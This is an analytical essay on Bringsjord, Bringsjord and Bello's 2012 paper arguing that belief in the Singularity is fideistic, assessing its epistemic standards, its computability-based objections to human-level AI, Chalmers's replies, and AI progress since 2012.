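# Bringsjord's argument that belief in the Singularity rests on faith

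## What the paper claims and the standards of belief it applies

*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* is a philosophical paper by Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, published in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a volume edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. The three writers argue that people who expect computing machines vastly more intelligent than humans to exist within a century hold that expectation on faith. Fideism, from the Latin *fides* ("faith"), is the philosophical view that some truths are a matter for faith and not for reason. The writers leave open whether the machines will arrive, since their claim is about the grounds people have for expecting them.

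Selmer Bringsjord works on computer science and cognitive science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. At the time of publication, Alexander Bringsjord was at the company Motalen and Bello was at the US Office of Naval Research. The editors had asked economists, computer scientists, philosophers and futurists what a technological singularity would be and what could confirm or refute the idea. They placed this chapter in the book's "Skepticism" part. Two short commentaries follow it, one by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and one by Michael Anissimov.

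Bringsjord and Bringsjord were harsher in an earlier version, a July 2011 extended abstract also called *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. They concluded that the belief is "not to be taken seriously" unless one welcomes it as "a religious view of the lowest order". The 2012 chapter ends more gently, comparing believers in the Singularity to friends who assert religious doctrines without argument, and whom one does not declare wrong for that reason.

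### The event and the argument for it

Bringsjord and his co-authors define The Singularity (S) as the arrival on Earth, in less than a century, of computing machines vastly more intelligent than human persons. They set aside other ideas that some writers include in the term, such as the hope that people will one day exist without biological bodies. They consider a century generous. The statistician I. J. Good, writing in 1965, expected such a machine by 2000. Vinge predicted in 1993 that it would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted 2030.

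Good also supplied the argument that the 2012 paper examines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put this reasoning into numbered premises, and the 2012 paper adopts his notation. AI is machine intelligence at the human level, AI+ is intelligence above it, and AI++ is intelligence far above it, which Chalmers defines as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The 2012 paper states the Good–Chalmers argument as follows.

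1. There will be AI, created by humans.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, created by AI.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, created by AI+.
4. Therefore there will be AI++; that is, S will occur.

The argument is valid. Premises 1 and 2 imply AI+, and AI+ and premise 3 imply AI++, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Good's reasoning belongs to the third premise, since it starts from a machine that already surpasses us. The authors attach his reasoning to the second premise, apparently because Chalmers first gives a shorter version of the argument in which the step from AI+ to AI++ comes second.

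The paper also drops two qualifications that Chalmers included in every line of his argument. His first premise is that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters", and the next two include the words "soon after, absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Without the clause on defeaters, a war that ended all research would make the first premise false, so the paper's premises are easier to doubt than the ones Chalmers defended. Without the time limits, the argument no longer yields S as the paper defines it, because all three premises could be certain and the machines might still take four hundred years to arrive.

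Bringsjord and his co-authors noticed that Chalmers was considering a timescale of centuries, which they set aside as too long for a "foreseeable future". They therefore represent believers in S with an argument that Chalmers offered for a slower and more conditional conclusion. Chalmers did report a nearer expectation, a credence "somewhere over one-half" that human-level AI would exist before 2100, but this concerns only the first premise.

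### A class of events modelled on miracles

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello apply their standards only to beliefs about events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed ("wutr"), not to everyday beliefs. An event is temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past or the immediate future. Their examples include the First World War, an earthquake that drops a large part of California into the Pacific, and the Second Coming. A claim is weighty and unseen if it directly entails some being or event that involves so far invisible beings, and if knowing of that being or event would lead rational people to change their beliefs and behaviour significantly. S meets both conditions, because nobody has seen the machines and people who expect them already think about how to prepare. They cite Chalmers as a level-headed example of such a person.

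This class comes from the philosophy of religion. The paper quotes the Letter to the Hebrews, which describes faith as confidence in things hoped for but unseen, and takes its model cases from the Christian creeds, such as the virgin birth and the Resurrection. A breach of physical law in a remote, lifeless corner of the universe would hardly count as a miracle, because nothing important depends on it.

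The parallel concerns the grounds for belief. The authors write that they are "in no way saying" that S is supernatural, only that it has the same three properties as the miracles, and that one may therefore ask the same questions about anyone's reasons for accepting it. Eden and colleagues obscure this in their overview of the volume, where they list the chapter among works that find the singularity religious rather than scientific. The authors treat orthodox Christian thought as supported by argument. Leibniz, William Paley and the contemporary Oxford philosopher Richard Swinburne all gave reasons for what they believed, and the authors complain that believers in S have done less.

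Danaher (2015) later made a similar comparison in *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters*. Sceptical theists hold that humans are in no position to judge God's reasons for permitting evil, and Danaher likened a step in Nick Bostrom's case for the dangers of superintelligence to one that they make. He compares two moves in argument, which is narrower than classifying everyone who holds a belief, but he too concludes that the debate about superintelligence needs to attend to its standards of argument.

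### Chisholm's scale and the three standards

The paper measures how much support a proposition has on a nine-grade scale borrowed from the epistemologist Roderick Chisholm. The middle grade is "counterbalanced", which means that the evidence favours neither the proposition nor its denial and a purely rational agent would bet on neither side. Four grades rise from there to certain, and four descend to certainly false.

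The lowest of the positive grades is probable. An American jury may not convict Jones of murder if the evidence makes his guilt merely probable. It needs roughly the next grade, beyond reasonable doubt. Evident propositions rank above that, and are mostly ones that people accept because they perceive them. For example, if someone in good health and free of drugs sees a coffee cup on the desk, it is evident to them that a cup is there. It is not certain, because they could still be hallucinating. The authors reserve certain, the highest grade, for the truths of formal logic, for 1 = 1, and for what a person cannot doubt about himself or herself, such as "I exist" or "It seems to me that I'm sad".

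With these grades Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello define three views about what belief in a weighty, unseen and temporally removed event requires.

- **Rationalism** requires a deductive argument whose steps are valid and whose premises are at least probable. In the strong form every premise must be certain, so that the argument is an outright proof. In the moderate form the premises must be at least evident, and in the weak form at least probable.
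- **Empiricism** requires direct sense perception, by a person with normal faculties, of the being or event itself. A valid argument may then carry the belief further.
- **Fideism** holds that one ought to believe despite having little or no evidence. The authors restate this in terms of arguments: every argument for the event has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

Fideists also differ in degree, from the most timid, who believe a conclusion even though some premise is only counterbalanced, to the bravest, who believe what is self-contradictory. The authors place the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard among the bravest.

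The authors say in a parenthesis that they hold strong rationalism themselves. They expect readers to ask whether any belief of the relevant kind could meet its standard, and they reply in a footnote that whatever follows validly from 1 = 1 would be certain, such as "1 = 1 or Q", where Q is any proposition. The example does little to help, since its first half makes it certain and it gives nobody a reason to believe Q.

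The weak form has the opposite fault, because it grades premises one at a time. Chisholm's grades are not numbers, but suppose that "probable" means more likely than not. Give the first premise of the Good–Chalmers argument a probability of 0.6, and give each later step 0.6 on condition that the one before it has happened. Each premise passes, but the probability of the whole sequence is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. The paper does mention a "weakest-link principle", by which an argument is only as strong as its weakest inferential link, but a chain of uncertain steps is weaker than its weakest link.

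### The inference, and a test case

Bringsjord and his co-authors use these definitions to argue by elimination. They hold that the basis for believing S must conform to rationalism, empiricism or fideism. They rule out empiricism because nobody has perceived the machines. They contend that the Good–Chalmers argument does not satisfy even the weak form of rationalism, since there are mathematical grounds for doubting its first premise and the state of AI in 2012 gave them no reason to think all three premises probable. That leaves fideism, which they allow may be acceptable in religion but reject in science and engineering.

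Whether belief in the Singularity is fideist depends on whether it meets the standard of weak rationalism. A belief can fall short of proof and of evident premises without being fideist, and the authors concede this when they call weak rationalism "the last possible escape from fideism". Their own commitment to strong rationalism therefore does not support the charge. They still recommend that standard, so we can ask how it and its rivals handle a forecast that most people would think respectable.

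If astronomers announced that a large asteroid would strike the Earth in forty years, the strike would be weighty and well in the future. Whether it would be unseen depends a little on the wording, since the 2012 definition refers to invisible beings and a telescope can show the asteroid. In 2011, Bringsjord and Bringsjord required only that the event be "as of yet invisible", and by that test the strike clearly belongs to the class.

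Empiricism as defined forbids belief in the asteroid strike, because nobody can perceive an event that has not happened. S would therefore have failed this standard whatever machines could do in 2012, as would any other claim about a future event. A looser reading would count observations of the asteroid, together with a calculation, as enough. Bringsjord and his coauthors themselves read the definition loosely when they turn to miracles. They class Gary Habermas's case for the Resurrection and Swinburne's case for the Incarnation as empiricist, although nobody now alive witnessed either event. If the testimony of past witnesses can stand in for perception of a past event, it is hard to see why present observations could not do the same for a future one. A believer in S who points to measured progress in machines would then also have a claim to be an empiricist.

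Strong rationalism forbids belief in the strike as well. The forecast depends on measured positions and the law of gravitation, and neither is certain. The measurements are evident at best, and the law rests on observation and could be denied without contradiction. The same reasoning would exclude belief in a predicted eclipse and in most important scientific forecasts. Moderate rationalism probably excludes belief in the strike too, since we do not perceive laws of nature. Only weak rationalism permits the astronomers to believe their forecast.

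Vinge made a related complaint in his commentary in *Singularity Hypotheses*, writing that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. The sciences, he wrote, aim to combine it with observations and experiments planned to disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible. Technology forecasters can seldom do even this, so Vinge advised planners to consider several scenarios and watch for the symptoms and benchmarks of each. He did not mind if some of the people involved acted partly on faith because, although entrepreneurs without any would fail less often, many inventions would come later or not at all.

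The authors could reply that they demand proof only for a small class of momentous claims, so ordinary beliefs about the weather or the bus timetable are unaffected. They could add that a government can start work on deflecting an asteroid without believing that it will strike, because a modest probability of disaster is reason enough to act. Chalmers defends attention to the singularity in the same way, arguing that even a small chance of so large an event makes it worth thinking about. Separating preparation from belief is coherent, but it means that S fares no worse under strong rationalism than the asteroid strike does, so we cannot use that standard to show what is wrong with believing in S. To distinguish the two, we have to ask how probable the premises are, which is an ordinary question about evidence.

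### Mistaken believers and fideists

Soon after the abstract appeared, readers of the forum LessWrong discussed it in the thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*. One commenter, apparently the user Normal_Anomaly, objected that fideists think they have no evidence and need none, whereas most people who expect S think they need evidence and have it. If their evidence is poor, the worst one can say is that they are wrong.

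This is a good objection, and it applies to the chapter as well as to the abstract. All three of the chapter's standards are views about what a person *ought* to believe. Someone whose argument fails has fallen short of a standard, but has not necessarily adopted a different one. A juror who convicts because of a forged letter still cares about evidence. The elimination leaves out people like this juror, who accept rationalism or empiricism but apply it badly. If the Good–Chalmers argument is bad, its defenders most naturally belong in this group. It would be odd for a fideist to argue as Chalmers does. He explains in *The Singularity: A Reply* that he set out premises, and arguments for each premise, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to be clear about which premises to reject.

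The singularity hypothesis can be criticized whether or not belief in it rests on faith. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, contends that the hypothesis of rapid self-improvement to superhuman intelligence depends on assumptions about growth that have too little support.

Bringsjord and his co-authors could answer that their definition, in its final form, does not depend on anyone's state of mind. In 2011 Bringsjord and Bringsjord described fideism as believing with no evidence, or even because of evidence to the contrary. The chapter has "little or no evidence" instead, and adds the condition about arguments. Under that condition, a person is a fideist if every argument for the belief contains a weak premise, even if the person thinks the premise is strong. The inference then holds, but the charge is much milder, because calling believers in S fideists now means only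 that their arguments are not good enough. An astronomer who predicted a collision because of a misplaced decimal point would also be a fideist under this definition.

Philosophers of religion usually mean more by "fideism". The entry *Fideism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins with Alvin Plantinga's definition, "exclusive or basic reliance upon faith alone", accompanied by a disparagement of reason. Neither Good nor Chalmers displays this attitude to reason. The entry does give the authors some support, since it reports that "faith", which once meant something like trust, came to mean holding beliefs without enough evidence to warrant them. It also cautions that few people have ever called themselves fideists and that the word is mainly a term of abuse.

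A fideist need not be irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Bishop distinguishes supra-evidential fideism, a commitment that goes beyond the evidence, from counter-evidential fideism, which goes against it. Bishop defends the first where the evidence leaves a question open and the commitment meets certain moral conditions, and he argues that nobody can show it to breach an epistemic obligation. The timid fideist described by Bringsjord and his co-authors, who accepts a counterbalanced premise, is close to the case Bishop permits. They would need a further argument to show that this fideist is irrational, and they mostly rely on earlier Christian thinkers' scorn for fideism. One of the thinkers they cite is Blaise Pascal, whom the encyclopedia lists among the four philosophers most often called fideists, though it questions how well the label fits. Pascal held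 that reason cannot settle whether God exists and that one should wager that he does. In a footnote, Bringsjord and his co-authors themselves treat that wager as a kind of fideism.

### Every argument, or one

To show that belief in S is fideistic, Bringsjord and his co-authors must show that *every* argument for S has a weak premise. They examine only one, which they call the dominant basis for the belief. Eden and colleagues give another, the Argument from Acceleration: technological progress has long been accelerating, there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades, and if it does it will transform human life radically, so such a transformation is likely. Chalmers also supports his first premise with an argument that Bringsjord and his co-authors do not grade: the human brain is a machine, people will before long be able to emulate it, and an emulation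 would be AI.

Judging arguments one at a time can also mislead. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in another chapter of the same volume, point out that people tend to underestimate outcomes that can come about in many ways, and they think an intelligence explosion is one of these. If there were five independent routes to human-level AI, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, an argument that relied on any single route would have a premise well below counterbalanced. Yet the chance that at least one route succeeds would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Weak rationalism can accommodate this if the believer takes "at least one route will succeed" as the premise, but a critic who rebuts the routes one at a time would never address that premise.

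Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello can fairly say that the burden of proof lies with believers, and that by defeating the best-known argument for the Singularity they challenge believers to produce a better one. They also responded to another argument, by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in his own chapter arranged the great advances of history at ever shorter intervals that converge around 2040. In a printed comment replying to him, they called people who expect the Singularity "irrational fideists". They asked whether the arrival of human-level machines follows from the growth of computing power, prizes won by neural networks, or the spacing of past breakthroughs, and answered no in each case.

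Bringsjord and his co-authors were right that continued acceleration does not follow from past acceleration. But no trend entails its own continuation, and the Argument from Acceleration is inductive. The charge of fideism requires them to show that continued acceleration is no better than counterbalanced. On that point they remark that Schmidhuber chose his advances to suit his own kind of research. The remark has some force, because Schmidhuber himself had admitted that the pattern might reflect how people remember the past, with recent events taking up more room than distant ones.

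## The deductive argument and the limits of computation

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello also object to the Good–Chalmers argument on grounds that do not depend on trends or the state of AI in 2012. This objection comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. They mainly dispute the first premise, that humans will create AI. If human minds can do something that no computer can, perhaps no computer will ever match them.

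### Turing machines and what lies beyond them

The central model in this theory is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. A Turing machine can compute anything that a laptop or a data centre can, though usually far more slowly.

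No computer program can solve certain well-defined problems. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If some program H always answered this correctly, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then loops for ever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. If D stops when run on its own text, H must have answered yes, so D loops. If D loops, H must have answered no, so D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

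Mathematicians can still define machines that would solve the halting problem. The 2012 chapter uses the example of infinite-time Turing machines, which Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis defined in 2000. These work like ordinary Turing machines but can carry on after infinitely many steps. A "limit" step follows steps 1, 2, 3 and so on. At this step, the head returns to the start and each cell holds the value it had settled on (or 1, if it never settled). To solve the halting problem, the machine writes 0 in a spare cell and simulates the program, changing the 0 to 1 if the program stops. It then reads the cell at the limit step. Information processing that could compute functions no Turing machine can is called hypercomputation, and nobody has built a device that does it.

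### The proof that the first premise is not certain

Bringsjord and his co-authors begin by trying to show only that the first premise is not certain. They ask the reader to suppose three things.

1. Human persons are information-processing machines more powerful than Turing machines, for instance infinite-time Turing machines.
2. AI uses ordinary, Turing-level information processing.
3. The process of creating AI is itself Turing-computable.

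They write that one can easily prove from these suppositions that AI never reaches the human level, and they leave the proof to the reader. The first supposition implies that humans can compute some function that no Turing machine can, such as the one that settles the halting problem. The second implies that no AI can compute more than a Turing machine can. Every AI therefore lacks an ability that humans have, so none reaches the human level.

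The proof does not need the third supposition, because the second already keeps every AI at the Turing level. The third would matter only if we gave up the second and had to rule out hypercomputing humans building hypercomputing machines. The proof does need the unstated premise that a machine at the human level must be able to compute every function that humans can. The authors could add this as a fourth supposition, since they need only their suppositions to be consistent.

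The suppositions imply the denial of the first premise, so if they are consistent, that denial is consistent too. In that case, the first premise does not follow from the axioms of logic or of a standard set theory such as ZF, from which mathematicians can derive most of ordinary mathematics. The authors conclude that the premise is not certain.

That conclusion does not follow on Bringsjord and his co-authors' own account of certainty. They list "I exist" among the propositions that are certain on Chisholm's scale, yet "I exist" is not a theorem of set theory, and its denial is consistent with the whole of mathematics. They could repair the argument by adding that the first premise is neither a truth of logic nor something people cannot doubt about themselves, and that nothing else is certain. But then they would not need infinite-time Turing machines, because it is just as consistent to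 suppose that a comet destroys civilisation tomorrow, which would also make the premise false.

The conclusion itself is uncontroversial, since no forecast about technology is certain. Bringsjord and his coauthors complain that they have not seen "epistemic humility" among people who proclaim the arrival of superintelligent machines. But Chalmers, whose argument they chose to examine, had shown it by giving modest credence to human-level AI.

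### From consistency to reasonable doubt

Bringsjord and his co-authors then draw a much stronger conclusion from the same reasoning. They say it is enough to show that none of the three premises is evident or even beyond reasonable doubt, and they call this answer "water-tight". They argue that some people think the human mind processes information above the Turing limit, and that it is not beyond reasonable doubt that these people are wrong.

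Being consistent with the evidence is not enough to make a doubt reasonable; there must also be some reason for it. In most murder trials, the evidence is consistent with the defendant having an unknown twin, but juries convict anyway because nothing suggests that the twin exists. The paper cites two works from 2003 as the reason for its doubt, a short paper by Bringsjord and van Heuveln and Bringsjord and Zenzen's book *Superminds*, but does not set out their arguments. This step is therefore only as good as the case those works make for hypercomputing minds.

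The claim that the mind hypercomputes also doesn't count against the second and third premises, which are conditional. "If there is AI, there will be AI+" is about what would follow if machines reached the human level. Believing that they never will is not by itself a reason to doubt this premise, and in classical logic a conditional with a false antecedent is true. At most, the claim is a reason to doubt the first premise.

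Michael Anissimov's printed commentary focused on this passage. He found it hard to see the basis for the claim that humans are more powerful than Turing machines. He wrote that Occam's razor and decades of cognitive science favour viewing the brain as a massively parallel Turing machine. (Parallel processing adds speed but no new computable functions.) He also argued that Turing machines can compute intelligence, because they can compute anything that any algorithm can, according to the Church–Turing thesis, and almost all cognitive scientists suppose that intelligence is a collection of "fuzzy algorithms". He suspected that people who hold the contrary view start from a feeling that humans are special and look for reasons afterwards, and he compared their view to the belief in an immaterial soul that animates the body.

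Anissimov treats a supposition as an assertion. The passage he quotes begins with "suppose", and a proof of consistency needs no evidence that its suppositions are true, so his reply does not refute the proof. His reply does bear on the step to reasonable doubt, which requires evidence. Even there, his argument rests mostly on the claim that intelligence consists of algorithms, which is the point in dispute. The Church–Turing thesis is about algorithms and does not determine whether minds do anything else.

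William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, makes a more careful case against Bringsjord in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), which he wrote as the "Yes" half of a planned debate book in which Bringsjord was to write the "No". He argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of cognition uncomputable, and that no such proof has won the general acceptance that the proof about the halting problem has. He concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think AI will not succeed, which is a weaker claim than that it will. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, he adds that many people agree that the brain is not a computer, but that the goal is to create something functionally equivalent to a brain, not to recreate one.

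Bringsjord could say that the lack of an accepted proof leaves the question unsettled, and that this is enough for reasonable doubt. Even if we grant this and give hypercomputing minds one chance in five, the probability of the first premise falls by at most twenty percentage points. That chance is far too large for a jury to ignore, but the premise could still be probable, which is all that weak rationalism requires. This doubt alone would reduce the premise to counterbalanced only for someone who thinks that hypercomputing minds are about as likely as not and that no machine could share their power.

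### Can a machine build a more powerful kind of machine?

Bringsjord made a bolder use of computability theory in a companion paper, *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012), one of 26 contributions to a journal symposium on Chalmers's article. Chalmers summarises the paper in his reply to the symposium, using M2 for systems at the level of Turing machines and M3 for systems above that level. The main argument is that M2 systems can never create M3 systems, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++, and one of the three premises must be false. A secondary argument, which has the same form as the proof in the chapter, is that humans are at M3 and AI can only be at M2, so AI never reaches the human level.

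The claim about creation is a theorem for programs. If one Turing machine could write a program that solved the halting problem, and a second could run it, a single Turing machine could do both and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Chalmers gave four replies, two mainly to each argument. He first argued that even if humans are in M2, AI++ need not be in M3, because M2 already contains an enormous range of intelligence, from mice to apes to ordinary people to Einstein. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the top of that range, so there is room above us for AI+ and AI++. Chalmers also objected that the argument in effect equates intelligence with computational class, and that this notion is too far from the ordinary one to bear on an argument about intelligence in the ordinary sense.

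Bringsjord restated his argument ten years later in the Mind Matters podcast episode *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*. His remarks there can serve as an answer, although he did not present them as one. If machines cannot climb from one class to a higher one, he said, only their speed can grow, and speed is not intelligence. Nobody thinks less of Aristotle because we don't know how fast he worked, or ranks Picasso above Rembrandt because Picasso painted quickly. Chalmers agrees about speed, having stipulated in 2010 that a faster system with no other relevant changes does not count as more intelligent.

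But two programs can run at the same speed on the same computer and still differ greatly in the problems they solve, as a good chess program differs from a bad one. Bringsjord made this point himself in the same episode, when he criticised forecasts that rely on faster hardware. He said the hard part is finding out which processes to run. A machine that found better processes would become more intelligent without leaving M2.

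The halting problem itself provides an example of such growth. A partial halting detector is a program that correctly determines whether some other programs stop and gives no verdict on the rest. If it always responds, answering "don't know" when it has no verdict, it must answer "don't know" about some programs that do stop, since otherwise it would solve the halting problem. A machine can find one of these by running all the undecided programs side by side until one stops, and can then add that program to the detector's list. The new detector is strictly more powerful than the old one, and the machine can repeat the process without end. A Mind Matters (2024) article, in an argument related to Bringsjord's, mistakenly claimed that a partial detector can only be obtained by using a more powerful one, and concluded that no AI can build an AI slightly more intelligent than itself and that the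 Singularity will not happen. The example refutes the claim that a Turing machine cannot build anything better than what it has, but each gain is tiny, so it does not show that an intelligence explosion is likely.

Chalmers's next reply was about the word "create". The theorem rules out a Turing machine that produces an M3 system using only its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, an AI that could observe and manipulate them might send out ordinary computable instructions that led to the assembly of an M3 machine. He is right, because if there were a finite blueprint for a physical hypercomputer, some Turing machine could print it. For any finite string, some Turing machine does nothing but print it. Finding the right blueprint would still be hard, but no theorem rules out printing it or building the machine.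 In the podcast Bringsjord repeated that "a machine at one level cannot create a machine at another level", without distinguishing between writing a program and assembling a device.

The other two replies concern the human mind. Chalmers saw little reason to think that humans are at M3. Bringsjord gave no argument for it in the companion paper, and elsewhere he appealed to Gödelian arguments, which Chalmers thinks fail. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine can recognise, has some arithmetical sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that humans can see that such a sentence is true and therefore surpass any machine. A common objection is that the sentence is true only if the system is consistent, and we might be unable to tell whether a system complicated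 enough to describe our own reasoning is consistent.

Bringsjord's position is more complicated than Chalmers's summary suggests. He told Mind Matters that Penrose is "fundamentally right" but that his reasoning "is poor and fails". He objected that Gödel's result depends on restrictions, such as finite methods and recognisable axioms, that need not apply to human mathematicians. He prefers his own argument in *The Modal Argument for Hypercomputing Minds*, which tries to avoid this difficulty. He also pointed out that mathematicians reason about infinite structures, which no algorithm can contain because algorithms are finite. This is weak evidence, since mathematicians' proofs about infinite sets are also finite strings of symbols, and a computer can check them.

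Finally, Chalmers argued that even if humans are at M3, AI need not remain at M2. He wrote that "if we are natural systems", then presumably some noncomputational natural processes underlie our intelligence, and there is no obvious reason why engineers could not use them in an artificial system. Bringsjord had simply assumed that our resources for creating AI are at M2. The chapter's second and third suppositions have the same weakness. They can be assumed in a proof of consistency, but they need support when used to raise a real doubt. Chalmers had already written in 2010 that an AI need not be a computational system, and that Penrose himself regards the brain as a mechanical system that relies on nonalgorithmic quantum processes.

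Bringsjord rejects the assumption that we are natural systems. In Mind Matters' *Exploring the Mind-Brain Relationship and Challenging Materialism* (2025), he explained an argument from his chapter "Mathematical Objects Are Non-Physical, So We Are Too". It builds on the work of the philosopher James Ross, one of his teachers, who held that formal thinking has a determinate meaning and that nothing physical does. A triangle on a blackboard, for example, might stand for all triangles or only for isosceles ones. Ross concluded that formal thinking is not a physical process, and Bringsjord argues that the person doing the thinking is not physical either.

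If Bringsjord is right, engineers cannot copy the mind by copying the brain's physics, and Chalmers's last reply loses its starting point. But the case against the first premise then depends on a disputed thesis about the nature of persons as well as on mathematics. Even if a mind is immaterial, it may not hypercompute, and a machine might still match its performance. For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour and dispositions to behave. A person answers only finitely many questions in a lifetime, so some Turing machine would give exactly the same answers, if only by looking them up in a table. Nobody could make that table in advance, so this is not a way to build AI, but it means that no record of what people have done could prove that they surpass every Turing machine.

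### From neutrality to impossibility

In the 2012 chapter, Bringsjord and his co-authors were neutral about whether S is true. But when Bringsjord was asked in the podcast, which Mind Matters released in December 2022, why he was sceptical, he answered that he was "not just skeptical", because the Singularity is "a mathematical impossibility". He had probably not changed his mind, since the companion paper had already argued in 2012 that no chain of ordinary machines could lead to AI++.

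The charge of fideism concerns belief in S, which puts the Singularity within a century. Chalmers argues for AI++ within centuries, so he need not believe S. But he would be wrong on any timescale if the Singularity were mathematically impossible. His qualification "absent defeaters" would not protect him, because a defeater only blocks a capacity that exists, and machines that could never build anything above their own level would lack that capacity. He therefore has to answer the claim of impossibility, and his first two replies are enough to defeat it.

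Bringsjord's claim also does not meet the standard of strong rationalism he recommends to others. The theorem about Turing machines is certain, but concluding from it that superintelligence is impossible requires a disputed opinion about what intelligence is, namely that only a move to a higher computational class would count as a great increase in intelligence.

Bringsjord's later remarks agree with what he said on the podcast. Mind Matters' *Exploring the Capabilities and Limitations of AI with Dr. Selmer Bringsjord*, an undated episode, reports his view that AI systems still lack the rigorous, determinate reasoning that Ross described. In Word on Fire's *Selmer Bringsjord on Life and Logic* (2024), he called the human mind "stunningly more powerful" than computing machines, partly because of its connection to a body. He also warned there that AIs are becoming more powerful, autonomous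 and intelligent, and that they "conceivably might Destroy us", giving the successors of today's combat drones as his example. This warning is compatible with his denial of the Singularity, because a weapon can kill people without being more intelligent than they are.

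## The observational evidence and whether the premises are probable

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello also gave what they called "out-of-the-armchair" reasons for doubting that humans will create AI. They asked what anyone could perceive in 2012 that pointed to human-level machines, and answered "Nothing". They wrote that a sharp toddler was far better than any machine at communicating in natural language. They said machines did no better at computer programming, which ought to suit them. No machine, they argued, could write a program from the mathematical specification of an arbitrary function on the natural numbers, even if the function was as simple as those in an introductory programming class.

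Bringsjord and his co-authors first used these observations to argue that the first premise is not evident, which hardly anyone would dispute. Weak rationalism requires only that the premises be probable, but they used the same observations to deny this too. By their count AI began over two thousand years ago with Aristotle's logic, and computers now move information far faster than the brain does, yet no machine could solve problems at the level of "a mediocre novice". They therefore thought it "highly unlikely" that humans would produce AI, and saw no reason to think that AI would produce AI+. They conceded that this "isn't much of an argument".

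The observational argument relies on past failure, so its strength depends on whether the failure continues. Bringsjord defended this reasoning in a 2022 Mind Matters podcast, saying that after enough failed attempts, researchers have to conclude "inductively" that there is a fundamental problem. But by the same reasoning, successes must count as evidence for human-level machines.

### The programming test

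Taken literally, the 2012 programming test is impossible to pass, because some functions can be specified exactly but not computed by any program. For example, let f(n) be 1 if the nth computer program stops when run on its own text, and 0 otherwise. The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable shows that no program can compute f.

No machine can pass the test even when it covers only functions that have programs. Take any program P that needs no input, and specify a function g that is 1 everywhere if P eventually stops and 0 everywhere if it does not. Either way g is constant, so a one-line program computes it. Suppose a machine could always turn such specifications into correct programs. We could give it the specification of g, run the program it returned on the input 0, and learn from the output whether P stops. Doing this for every P would solve the halting problem, which no machine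 can do, so no such machine can exist. Human programmers cannot pass this test either, unless they hypercompute.

The fair version of the test uses classroom functions. In his commentary, Vinge called this an interesting milestone and wrote "Tell me more!", because it sounded feasible with the computers and software of 2012, at least at a level competitive with people. He was probably right. Many textbook specifications are almost programs already. The factorial function is usually defined by f(0) = 1 and f(n + 1) = (n + 1) × f(n), and nearly the same equations are valid code in a language such as Haskell. Other specifications give a condition that a computer can check, such as "the smallest prime greater than n". A machine can automatically write a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number meets the condition. The program may be too slow to be practical, but it computes the function.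 A more demanding test would require efficient programs or use conditions that a computer cannot check directly.

### Conversation, code and proofs since 2012

Neither observation describes the machines of 2026. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says the "popular conception of the Turing test" went "whooshing by". This is a company's opinion of its own industry, not a test result, and Bringsjord would want a stricter test. He told Mind Matters that a chatbot might fool Einstein for thirty seconds, so a meaningful game has to last a long time and allow any judge. But the 2012 paper compared machines with a toddler, and current machines can discuss tax law and explain proofs, which no toddler can do.

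Bringsjord proposed easier tests in the same podcast. He said no machine could take a single sentence and instantly write a coherent 500-word story from it. He also gave an arithmetic puzzle: if Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five, how many more do they need to reach the seventh prime number, and why? The answer is nine, because the seventh prime is 17. He gave machines "no chance" of answering. Current chatbots routinely write such stories and solve such puzzles.

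For programming, the organisation METR estimates how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an AI system completes about half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives this length as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026. Practical tasks like these seldom come with a mathematical specification, so they don't repeat the 2012 test, but a system that completes 12-hour tasks about half the time is well past the mediocre novice.

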